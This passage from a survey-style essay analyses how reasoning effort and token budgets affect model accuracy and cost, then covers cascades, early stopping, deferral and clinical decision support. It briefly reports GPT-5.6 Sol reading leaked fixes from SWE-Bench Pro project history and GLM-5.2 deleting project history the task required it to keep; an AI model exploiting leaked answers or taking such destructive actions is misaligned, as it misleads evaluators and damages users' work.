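Extra reasoning usually helped much more with text than with images. Averaged over 18 models, it raised the whole-group score by 28.5 points on following strict instructions and by 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures. A lack of room for improvement can't explain the difference. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon failed a third of the vision groups and almost half of the mathematical ones. Extra reasoning fixed nearly all the mathematical failures but hardly any of the visual ones.

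The number of extra tokens used per additional correct answer also varied widely. GPT-6.2 Astra used 190 more thinking tokens per question and answered 2.9% more questions correctly, or about 6,600 tokens per additional correct answer. Carbon used about 140,000. Providers count tokens differently, but that is unlikely to explain a 21-fold difference. Hydrogen used 13,000 more tokens per question with no overall gain in accuracy, because worse results on vision offset its improvement in mathematics.

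The first stretch of reasoning raised accuracy the most. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 8.0% of the groups right with no thinking, 36.6% with 1,000 tokens per question and 44.7% with about 3,500.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found similarly poor returns on harder visual tasks. Switching GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its xhigh setting raised the cost per item almost a hundredfold, while accuracy rose from 2.4% to 10.6%, or seven more correct answers out of 85. Claude Fable 5 was no more accurate at 31 times the cost. The paper concludes that the models had enough reasoning steps but failed to get the right evidence from the image.

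### Settings that added cost without accuracy

In HAL, Kapoor and colleagues compared two effort levels for four models across their benchmarks and scaffolds. Accuracy was equal or lower at the higher level in 21 of 36 comparisons (58%). The abstract says higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, ties and declines together would make up slightly more than half of the comparisons, so the result is evidence that higher effort had no consistent benefit, not that it did harm. For the three Anthropic models, "high" effort also allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens, fewer than Carbon used on an average question in Kelly and colleagues' test.

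The company FutureSearch, which builds research agents, tested effort levels on more than 150 web research tasks. These are the results from FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*, from low to high effort:

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% → 54.8% | $0.31 → $0.46 | 413 s → 375 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% → 55.0% | $0.24 → $0.55 | 159 s → 461 s |
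| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% → 47.9% | $0.05 → $0.14 | 390 s → 631 s |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% → 48.1% | $0.25 → $0.39 | 526 s → 582 s |

The article says GPT-5 lost three points, but its table shows a loss of 1.5, and it gives no error bars. On 150 tasks marked right or wrong, a score near 50% has a standard error of about four points, so none of these changes is convincing on its own. The rise in cost is much clearer. Even if Opus 4.6 really gained 1.9 points, each additional success cost about $16, and Opus 4.5 at low effort came within 0.1 points of Opus 4.6 for $0.31 per task.

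More reasoning effort can improve a model's accuracy and still be a poor use of money if another model is more accurate for the same price. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* compares models' marks for 900 student conversations with those of human raters. It measures agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Across all models, higher effort improved accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount. GPT-5.4's kappa rose from 0.701 with no reasoning to 0.760 at low effort and 0.763 at high effort, while the cost per thousand calls rose from $3.22 to $3.95 and $6.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.794 at low effort for $3.88, which made it more accurate than GPT-5.4 at every setting and cheaper at every setting except no reasoning.

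Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at several effort levels on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, command-line tasks and software repairs. They looked at individual tasks as well as totals, which can hide how many individual results change. The model Inkling solved 16 more science questions at medium effort than at low effort, but that total combines 21 questions it solved only at medium effort with 5 it solved only at low effort.

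The researchers also measured costs on the tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where extra reasoning was unnecessary. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On software repairs that it solved at every level, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as effort increased, partly because it made 28.4 calls per task instead of 14.7, and each call included the growing history. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, so "none" cost 4.6 times as much as "low".

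Customers rarely notice such waste, because they can't tell from a correct answer whether a cheaper setting would have produced it too. Sun and colleagues therefore call reasoning effort a credence good, the economists' term for a service, such as a car repair, where the buyer can't tell even afterwards how much was necessary.

### Reasoning past the right answer

Longer reasoning can also make a model miss a question it would have answered correctly at once. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to provoke this. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or code, and asks for the number of fruits, which is always two. With irrelevant probabilities, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. In its reasoning,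 it tried to use everything in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and more reasoning improved its accuracy when the distraction was code.

The paper's most dramatic result is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer, but the researchers did not set the length. They ranked five answers to each question by length, and an answer may be long because the model was already going wrong. The runs in which they requested more reasoning are a better test of cause and effect. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, longer reasoning did not lower accuracy.

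Newer studies have looked for the effect on ordinary problems. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two open models with 32 billion parameters between 500 and 16,000 tokens for each of 60 competition problems. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then declined, but each problem changes the score by 1.7 percentage points, so a small decline could be due to chance.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured how accurate six models would be if they answered at different points in their reasoning. On average, 41 to 74% of the reasoning came after the point of highest accuracy, and accuracy at the end was 6 to 13 points below that peak, though most of the late steps changed nothing. The decline is probably exaggerated, because the peak is the best of many noisy measurements. There is also no way to know in advance where the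 peak will be, and it varied even between attempts by the same model at the same question.

In Kelly and colleagues' results, only 3 of the 21 models had a lower overall score at the higher setting, and none lost more than 2.5 points. But one weakness that Gema and colleagues described has persisted. In 8% of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered version it was given.

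### Larger budgets for long tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the broadest tests of token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) held reasoning effort at a high setting and measured how success grew as agents used more tokens. Six models each made ten attempts at every task in five benchmarks. The researchers also reused data from two sets of security exercises covering up to ten models.

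The agents could submit an answer, keep working and submit again. In half of the attempts, they received feedback on whether each submission was correct, and in the other half, only confirmation that the system had saved it. When the history became too long, the agents replaced the earlier part with a summary.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
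|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Terminal-Bench seems to have little left to gain in the fourth column because its usual budget is already close to the largest one tested. After adjusting for this, its curve is nearly as steep as FrontierMath's. The curves for SWE-Bench Pro and the fifth benchmark, a medical one, did flatten. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 of its problems and the gains varied widely between models.

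These curves can't fall, because an attempt counts as successful once any of its submissions is correct, even if the agent later replaces that submission with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission in the condition without feedback, success rates were lower on most benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro was unaffected because agents that found a correct repair kept it.

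AISI found steadier growth on security exercises. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which it published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that each doubling of the token budget, up to 50 million, raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes longer exercises, in which a system has to complete many steps in a simulated network. Performance again rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, with gains of up to 59% between 10 and 100 million tokens and no plateau.

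Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues attributed this mainly to the newer models solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, while token savings were uneven. On one long security exercise, both the oldest and the newest of five models stopped improving as the budget grew. The oldest probably could get no further, while the newest had already completed most of the steps.

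Long tasks need large token budgets even when an agent works efficiently. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task took billions. This spread helps explain why average accuracy rises smoothly with the budget.

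### Plateaus that come from the measurement

Accuracy can level off because a test has become too easy, even if deliberation still helps. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) asks models which dictionary meaning a word has in a given sentence. Higher effort raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 95.0% to 95.6% and the much weaker GPT-5 Nano's from 77.0% to 84.3%. GPT-5.5 had little left to gain, and some of its answers marked wrong may reflect mistakes in the answer key.

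Small tests can produce apparent plateaus and reversals by chance. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 89 command-line tasks, only once per task at each effort level. At xhigh effort, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort and failed eight it had solved. If effort made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time. In a separate check with four runs per task, reversals were about as common as chance would predict, so Sun and colleagues don't interpret them as evidence that higher effort does harm. The same caution applies to the half-point drop that *The Reasoning Tax* reports for GPT-5.2 on a programming benchmark between medium and xhigh effort.

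Token caps are a better explanation for some benchmarks than for others. In McFadyen and colleagues' condition without feedback, 34% of attempts on Terminal-Bench were still going when they reached the limit of 10 million tokens, compared with less than 8% on each of the other four benchmarks. On those four, most attempts ended because the evaluation software stopped the agent after it submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. A different agent or prompt might have used the remaining tokens to try something new.

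Effort labels are also a poor guide to how many tokens different models use. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Gemini 4 Hydrogen used 601 thinking tokens per question at "low", while GPT-6.2 Astra used 204 at "xhigh". Even within one model, a higher label doesn't always mean more tokens. In the study of automated scoring, Gemini 3 Flash used 716 reasoning tokens per call at medium effort and 417 at high effort. Repeated samples gave the same pattern, so chance is an unlikely cause.

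Sun and colleagues point out that developers implement effort settings in different ways. Some train a model to respond to keywords, one interrupts the reasoning at a limit, and others penalise long answers during training. A chart of accuracy against effort labels therefore has no meaningful scale for effort, and evaluators should instead plot accuracy against the tokens or money each model used.

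Training can also make a model unable to benefit from a larger budget. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained several open models to solve problems within a fixed number of tokens and tested them on competition mathematics. One Qwen model trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens scored 34.8 points higher than the original at that budget, but 30.2 points lower when both could use 64,000. The trained models rarely used the extra tokens. A plateau in such a model's accuracy reflects its training, and another model might continue to improve on the same questions.

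Measurement errors can also create apparent gains from longer reasoning. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro left the correct fix in each project's history, where an agent could find it. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After they removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

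### Whether feedback explains the differences

AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in programming and mathematics, and less where feedback is absent or unreliable. McFadyen and colleagues ran agents with and without feedback on their submissions, which tests this directly. On Humanity's Last Exam, where agents had no tools, letting them resubmit raised accuracy by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. On Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, where agents could run programs, feedback made no significant difference, as one would expect if those tasks already let agents catch many of their own errors.

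SWE-Bench Pro fits this pattern less well. Agents there can also run programs, yet feedback raised the gain from 12.7 to 16.0 points. One likely reason is that an agent's own tests don't check everything the benchmark checks. In an example from Sun and colleagues, GLM-5.2 passed a task at a lower effort setting. At maximum effort it did more checking but also deleted part of the project's history that the task required it to keep.

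Agent logs give only indirect evidence. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that verified their results were 13 to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. But an agent close to a solution has more to verify, so success may partly cause the checking. At higher effort, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on command-line tasks it passed at both effort levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

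Other studies suggest that feedback is not the whole explanation. Kelly and colleagues gave their models no feedback, and reasoning still helped greatly with text. A model can recheck the letters of a word and catch an error, but reasoning longer about a picture seems to recover little of what the model first missed.

New evidence can also help. In *Proof of Time* (2026), agents judge scientific ideas using a fixed collection of earlier documents that doesn't contain the answers. Most models became more accurate when the message limit rose from 15 to 30 or 50, because they could gather and compare more evidence. By contrast, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that returns from longer reasoning flattened on questions that depend on knowledge, where thinking for longer doesn't supply facts the model never learned.

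The results better fit a broader rule, that extra computation helps when it can expose an error or bring in relevant information. This also explains why more agent steps can help when a higher effort setting doesn't. Each step can return a test result or a document, whereas longer reasoning within one call can use only the existing text. Even this rule has exceptions. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) calculated how completed runs by security agents would have scored if they had stopped at lower budgets. Success rose with budget on one set of exercises, but not reliably on a defensive investigation, although agents could use tools in both.

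### A ceiling or an affordable score

Comparing systems at equal cost can understate what a model can do if the budget is low. AISI measures a model's time horizon, here the length of task, in a human expert's time, that the model completes with 80% reliability. For the best models on its shorter security tasks, the time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Models also appeared to improve faster at the larger budget, where the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper.

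Risk assessors need to know about the upper end of the curve. A dangerous ability matters even if it is too expensive for everyday use, because a determined user may pay for it and falling prices will make it affordable to others. It may already be inexpensive. In AISI's March tests, runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

A company buying the same model for routine work has to consider the cost of each success. AISI and Irregular found that this cost first fell as the budget grew, because very short runs almost never succeeded, then rose because the agent kept using tokens on attempts that had already gone wrong. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every run used its full budget, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens at the lower limit and 167 million at the higher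 one. A buyer who can recognise a correct result would therefore do better with repeated short runs, although the risk assessor still needs the 30% figure.

Some high-budget scores count a task as solved if any of the agent's submissions is correct. These scores can also overstate what a buyer will get, because a buyer who can't reliably check the answers may pick a wrong one.

A single token budget is still useful for tracking progress over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens so that old and new models face the same conditions. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons on its existing tasks. AISI acknowledges that results under the cap understate what these models can do, so the trend shouldn't serve as an estimate of their limits.

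Evaluators can serve both buyers and risk assessors by plotting the score against the budget. Buyers can then compare systems at a cost they can afford, and risk assessors can check whether the score is still rising at the largest budget tested. If it is, the last score is only a lower bound on what the system can achieve. Evaluators should also report whether the model received feedback and which of its submissions counted toward the score.

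Evaluators can draw such a curve from one set of runs, without a separate experiment for each budget. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded. The score at any lower budget is the share of attempts that had succeeded within that budget. This shortcut assumes that an agent would have worked the same way under a lower limit. An agent that can see that it has few tokens left might skip checks or submit earlier, so evaluators should confirm the most important points on the curve with fresh runs.

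## Deciding when to stop, escalate or hand over

A buyer who has chosen a configuration doesn't have to run it in full on every case. The system can pause after each step of deliberation and take another only while

expected gain in accuracy × L > cost of the step,

where L is the error loss. The expected gain is the chance that the step fixes a wrong answer minus the chance that it spoils a right one. This is the value of computation applied one case at a time, and money already spent on the case doesn't count.

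The buyer has to estimate the gain for the case at hand, because an average mixes cases that deliberation corrects with cases that it can't change. Suppose that configuration C (long reasoning) runs after B (the larger model) on all 200 example cases. It fixes 15 of B's errors and introduces 3, an average gain of 6 points for $0.030 per case. Based on that average, the buyer should run C on every case if an error costs more than $0.50 and on none if it costs less. But B and C are both right on 157 cases and both wrong on 25, so running C on those 182 wastes money however much an error costs. On the 15 cases that C fixes, it is worth running if an error costs more than $0.03.

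### Four policies and their signals

Systems can apply the rule at several points. Early stopping ends a chain of reasoning before the model would end it. Adaptive sampling draws answers to the same question until enough of them agree. A cascade lets a cheap configuration answer first and passes doubtful cases to a more expensive one. A router chooses the configuration before any answer is generated, as Switchcraft does for tool-using requests. Routing saves the cost of the first answer, but the choice must be based on the question alone. Any of these policies can end by handing the case to a person, which is usually the most expensive step.

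Some designs fall in between. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a small model repeatedly decides whether to escalate while it is still writing, based on a running estimate of whether it will succeed. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) sets a maximum error rate instead of an error loss and looks for the cheapest policy that stays below it.

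The usual signals for stopping or escalating are agreement between answers, the model's confidence and a checker's verdict. Agreement is misleading when the model keeps making the same mistake, and confidence is uninformative when it is as high for wrong answers as for right ones. A checker can accept wrong answers, or cost more than the escalation it prevents. All three signals estimate whether the current answer is right, but the rule depends on whether the next step would improve it. Even a perfect detector of B's 40 errors would send all 40 to C, including the 25 that C also gets wrong.

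### Passing cases from B to C

Suppose all 200 cases go to B and a flag passes 40% of them on to C. The average cost per case is $0.010 + 0.4 × $0.030 = $0.022. Accuracy depends on which 80 cases the flag picks.

| Policy | Cost per case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| B for every case | $0.010 | 80.0% |
| C for every case | $0.030 | 86.0% |
| Cascade, random flags on 40% | $0.022 | 82.4% |
| Cascade, 40% flagged, including all 18 cases that C changes | $0.022 | 86.0% |
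| Cascade, flags on exactly B's 40 errors | $0.016 | 87.5% |
| Router, random 40% to C | $0.018 | 82.4% |
| Router, 40% to C, including the same 18 cases | $0.018 | 86.0% |

The cascade's value depends on how well the flag identifies cases where C makes a difference. If it finds every such case, the cascade is as accurate as C for about a quarter less money. With random flags, the cascade captures only 40% of C's gain. A simple mixture of B and C would reach 83.6% accuracy for the same $0.022, because it doesn't pay for B answers that it then discards. To match the mixture, a flag on 40% of the cases has to capture 60% of the gain.

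Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, prove a simple identity for this:

cascade accuracy = accuracy of first stage + share escalated × accuracy difference on escalated cases.

With the good flag, C is 15 points more accurate than B on the 80 escalated cases, which raises overall accuracy from 80% to 86% (80 + 0.4 × 15). With random flags, that difference is only 6 points.

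A cascade's cost, as a fraction of the cost of using the second stage alone, is roughly the first stage's price divided by the second's, plus the share of cases escalated. For B and C that is 1/3 + 0.4, or 73%. If more than two thirds of cases are escalated, the cascade costs more than C alone. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) makes the same point about unreliable small models, since every escalation means paying for a complete second answer. Escalated cases take 24 seconds instead of 20, although the average wait falls to 12.

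### Stopping inside a chain of reasoning

A system can stop a chain of reasoning early by interrupting it at intervals, asking for the current answer and deciding whether to accept that answer. A natural rule is to stop when several of these trial answers agree. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 versions of this rule on mathematics problems, and none met any of the standards for accuracy and savings they had set in advance. In 1,500 chains from one model, the first answer given three times in a row was right 50.5% of the time, while the final answers of the finished chains were right 90.7% of the time.

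The trial answers often seem to be placeholders. Early in a chain, rewording the request for an answer changed the answer 54% of the time. One rule that required twelve matching trial answers before stopping saved 32% of the tokens, but 216 of its stops settled on an answer that the chain later abandoned. The full chain would have corrected a mistake in 155 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in only 16.

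A method called DEER instead stops when the model's token probabilities for a trial answer are high. In the same tests, it saved 28% of the tokens and lost 0.5 points, while the best agreement rule lost 6.0 points for the same saving. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports a similar result for PUMA, which first looks for reasoning steps that repeat earlier ones and then checks the answer. PUMA used 26.2% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

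These results haven't carried over well. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audited ten methods on five models and eight benchmarks. On mathematics and science, Qwen3.5-4B scored 80.2% with full reasoning, 68.6% with DEER and 65.1% with PUMA. Different settings may explain part of the gap, and the audit reused PUMA's original detector without retraining it. But a buyer would face the same problem with a new model. No method was best in every test.

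The audit also estimated the potential gain from a perfect stopping rule. With gpt-oss-20b, choosing the shortest of twelve cut-offs that gave a correct answer raised accuracy on mathematics and science from 82.4% to 89.4%. This overstates the achievable gain, because choosing with the answer key gives the model up to twelve chances to be right by luck.

### Sampling until the answers agree

Agreement between separate samples is better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between trial answers within one chain. Mo and colleagues point out that each trial answer in a chain builds on the same earlier reasoning, whereas a majority vote across independent samples can correct accidental mistakes in some of them.

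A system that takes a majority vote over five samples can stop as soon as three agree, without affecting the result. If there are two possible answers and the model gives one of them 90% of the time, this takes 3.3 samples on average instead of five. But the samples have to run one after another, so at four seconds each the average wait is about 13 seconds.

Stopping before the result is certain saves more. According to *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025), the 2023 method Adaptive-Consistency used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also weights answers by the model's confidence. It cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7, with accuracy within 0.4 points of the full vote. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes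 a system that can stop after one sample if the model is confident enough. This reduced one small model's computation on school mathematics by up to 70% with no loss of accuracy.

All these savings are measured against a vote over a fixed number of samples, which may itself be poor value. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* argues that a model that solves 98% of a test on its first attempt needs only one sample for most questions. A method that halves the number of samples can still cost more than a single call.

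Adaptive sampling also requires customers to trust the provider if the provider runs it. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider can draw more samples than the rule requires and make each extra one look necessary. Customers can avoid this by running the stopping rule themselves.

### From FrugalGPT to decision gates

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes an early cascade built from commercial language models available in March 2023. A small trained model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the system accepts the answer if the score exceeds a threshold. For a set of financial headlines, the learned cascade used GPT-J first and accepted answers scoring above 0.96, then used J1-L and accepted answers scoring above 0.37, and sent the rest to GPT-4. This cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5 points more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because, on about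 6% of all headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a cheap model was right.

FrugalGPT's best-known cost saving, 98%, was on the headlines dataset when it only had to match GPT-4. When matching the best single model on other tasks, it saved 73.3% on legal sentences and 59.2% on reading comprehension. GPT-4's input price was 150 times GPT-J's, so running GPT-J first cost almost nothing in comparison. Similar price gaps still exist, but the saving also depends on the cost of scoring the answers. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes a later method with a reported saving of up to 60%, which seems to leave out the cost of the model that scores the answers.

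Rafe and Das give a more recent and more carefully measured example from automated decision gates, where a program has a model choose from a list of options and acts on the choice. Many of their models return a probability for each option instead of text. On 600 requests to a virtual assistant, each belonging to one of 150 categories, a small open model was right 86.3% of the time and a hosted model called Jev was right 91.3% of the time. When the quarter of requests on which the small model was least confident went to Jev, the cascade was right 92.7% of the time at 43% of Jev's cost.

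The identity implies that Jev was about 25 points more accurate than the small model on the escalated requests, compared with 5 points overall, so confidence was a very good signal of when to escalate here. The cascade answered only 8 more requests correctly than Jev, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to 2.8 points. The safest conclusion is that the cascade matched Jev's accuracy at less than half the cost.

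The small model had an advantage because its developers had adapted it from a model trained on this benchmark's training data. Kev-9B, which had no such training, passed 56% of the requests to Jev, and its cascade cost 8% more than Jev alone with no gain in accuracy. On business workflows, such as invoices and security incidents, the small model that had done well on the benchmark passed 94% of its decisions to Jev, and the cascade cost 19% more than Jev alone.

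Zellinger and Thomson found that a single large model usually beat a cascade on hard mathematics once an error cost more than ten cents, assuming delays cost nothing. The exception was a cascade starting with Llama 3.1 405B, which beat the large model alone at error costs of up to $10,000. Llama performed poorly on its own but was unusually good at judging its own answers. The researchers also used it to grade the test, which may have helped it somewhat.

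### Learned deferral for clinical text

A system can learn from past errors when to pass a case on, instead of relying on a confidence threshold. Kondadadi and Ortega (2026), in *L2D-Clinical*, did this for medical text with small task-specific classifiers and GPT-5-nano. A simple statistical model used 18 features, such as the classifier's uncertainty, the length of the text and the presence of phrases like "caused by", to predict whether the classifier was wrong.

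The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases found with the share of reported cases that are true.

| Task | Classifier alone | GPT-5-nano alone | Confidence threshold | Learned deferral | Share deferred by learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding harmful drug effects | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.921 | 0.928 | 7.0% |
| Classifying treatment outcomes | 0.887 | 0.967 | 0.971 | 0.980 | 16.8% |

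Deferral helped on drug effects even though GPT-5-nano was much worse overall than the classifier. GPT-5-nano tended to catch hedged statements that the classifier missed, such as discomfort that "may be related to the medication". Deferring a random 7% lowered the score to 0.903, so the gain again came from using the signal to choose which cases to defer. If a GPT-5-nano call costs 50 times as much as the classifier, as the researchers assume, the system costs about 9% as much as using GPT-5-nano for everything.

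The evidence is weaker than the scores make it look. On drug effects, accuracy across 500 sentences rose from 94.8% to 95.8%, a gain of five correct answers, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. For treatment outcomes, a label counted as correct if GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 agreed on it. This excluded the cases where they disagreed, presumably including many of the hardest, and the remaining labels may favour another GPT model.

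### A checker that has to run anyway

The clinical-note system that Fatehi and colleagues studied uses a verifier to check notes for unsupported claims, missing facts and misplaced information. If a note still fails after three rounds of checks, the system passes it from the small local model to GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1 took over 62 of the 250 notes. The combined system produced an acceptable note in 249 cases, compared with 246 for GPT-4.1 alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two of GPT-4.1's four failures came from conversations about trauma that its provider's content filter blocked, and the small model handled both. Only 26.8% of the small model's notes passed without revision, so most of its success came from the checks and the rounds of rewriting.

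A clinic that already requires such checks gets the routing signal without a separate scoring model. But the weaker writing model needs more checks, so this system's total bill rose by 74% even though spending on GPT-4.1 fell.

Acceptance also means only that a note satisfied the verifier. The dataset's own examples of good notes passed 32.4% of the time, mostly because they were less complete than the verifier requires. The small model's accepted notes were closer in wording to those examples than its rejected notes were, which is some independent evidence that the verdicts are informative. But no clinicians judged whether the accepted notes were correct.

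### Handing a case to a person

Suppose that a reviewer costs c per case, is always right, and would replace an answer that has probability p of being correct. Using the answer costs (1 − p) × L on average, so the system should hand over when

p < 1 − c ÷ L.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost if the estimates of p are accurate. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $20, the threshold is 75%. Configuration C is right in 86% of cases, so handing over every case would cost more than the errors it prevents. An answer with a 60% chance of being right should go to the reviewer, because the expected loss of $8 exceeds the $5 fee. If reviewers are wrong in a share h of cases, the threshold falls by h.

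Language models don't follow this rule by default. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how reliable a prediction was and asked whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when reliability was 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so when it was 91%. Neither size nor model family predicted these thresholds. The researchers also inferred the models' own estimates of their accuracy, and 66% of these were too high.

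Stating the costs in the prompt improved decisions, and longer reasoning improved them further. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 64.7% of the time by default, 75.8% when the prompt gave the cost ratio, and 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer. A Qwen model trained to write out the calculation got essentially every case right when the prompt supplied the reliability, but only about 84% when the prompt omitted it and the model made up a figure. The model had learned the arithmetic but not how to estimate its own accuracy, so it is safer to estimate p from the system's past results and apply the threshold in ordinary software.

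### Thresholds that drift

A threshold that works for one group of cases can fail for another. Rafe and Das chose thresholds for Jev that were meant to keep errors among accepted answers at 5%. On assistant requests, Jev could accept 93% of cases with an error rate of 4.9%. On business workflows, it could accept only 17%, and 5.8% of those were wrong.

Confidence can also become a poor guide to accuracy when the form of the question changes. Kev-9B adjusts its probabilities with a fixed correction that its developers fitted on questions with few options. On questions with 150 options, the correction raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 5.1 to 37.7 points.

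Learned rules have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues warn that FrugalGPT needs training examples similar to the cases it will handle. A hospital that buys a deferral rule tuned elsewhere may have different patients and note-taking habits, and a newer model behind the same interface. The hospital should refit the threshold on its own labelled cases, and do so again whenever the model changes.

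Statistical methods can guarantee a maximum error rate, but the system may have to accept fewer requests. To be 90% confident that errors stayed at or below 5%, Rafe and Das had to reduce the share of assistant requests that Jev accepted from 93% to 53%. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same population as those used to set the threshold, so it does not protect against drift.

### Errors that never reach the next step

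A cascade can't correct a mistake that its first stage makes with confidence, because no threshold can separate right from wrong among answers that all look certain. Gemma-4-31B, another model in the decision-gate study, was right in only 74.2% of the workflow decisions overall, but its token probabilities put at least 99.9% on its chosen option in 78% of them.

Unfamiliar cases cause a similar problem. At the threshold chosen for ordinary assistant requests, Jev accepted 31% of requests that belonged to none of the 150 categories. Adding an explicit "out of scope" option reduced this to 19.5%.

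When errors are expensive, these cases can far outweigh the savings. The good cascade from B to C gets 28 of 200 cases wrong. If 10 of those errors have confidence above the 75% threshold, the reviewer never sees them. At $20 per error, these 10 cost an average of $1 per case, about 45 times what the cascade costs to run.

Raising the threshold catches some confident errors but sends many more correct answers to the reviewer. A different signal may help more, such as a checker that doesn't rely on the first model's confidence or a second model that tends to make different mistakes. The buyer should also send a random sample of accepted answers for review, because flagged cases can't show how many errors the flag misses. Reviewing 5% of accepted answers would cost at most $0.25 per case in this example, and would also show when the threshold's performance has started to drift.

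## Clinical decision support as a test case

Clinical decision support is software that helps clinicians diagnose patients and decide on their care. Token costs would seem to matter least here, because a missed diagnosis can kill a patient, while a long debate between copies of a model costs cents. If an error does $1,000 of harm, an extra dollar of deliberation per case pays for itself if it prevents one error in a thousand cases. By this argument, a hospital should let its system deliberate for as long as possible.

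The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on four assumptions: more deliberation reduces errors, the errors it removes are the harmful ones, waiting is harmless, and money is the only scarce resource. A hospital, however, also has a limited number of scanners, beds and doctors. A chart with only token costs on its horizontal axis leaves out waiting time, the tests and treatments a system orders, and the time clinicians spend reviewing its output.

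### Net benefit instead of accuracy

The vertical axis needs changing too. Accuracy counts every error equally, but overlooking a disease usually does more harm than testing a healthy person for it. Accuracy is especially misleading for rare conditions. If 10% of patients have a disease, a system that calls everyone healthy is 90% accurate.

Decision-curve analysis, which *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) traces to a 2006 paper by Vickers and Elkin, replaces accuracy with net benefit. It starts from the treatment threshold, p, which is the probability of disease at which a clinician is equally willing to treat and not to treat. ("Treating" can also mean ordering a further test.) At the threshold, the expected benefit of treatment equals the expected harm:

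p × benefit to a sick patient = (1 − p) × harm to a healthy one.

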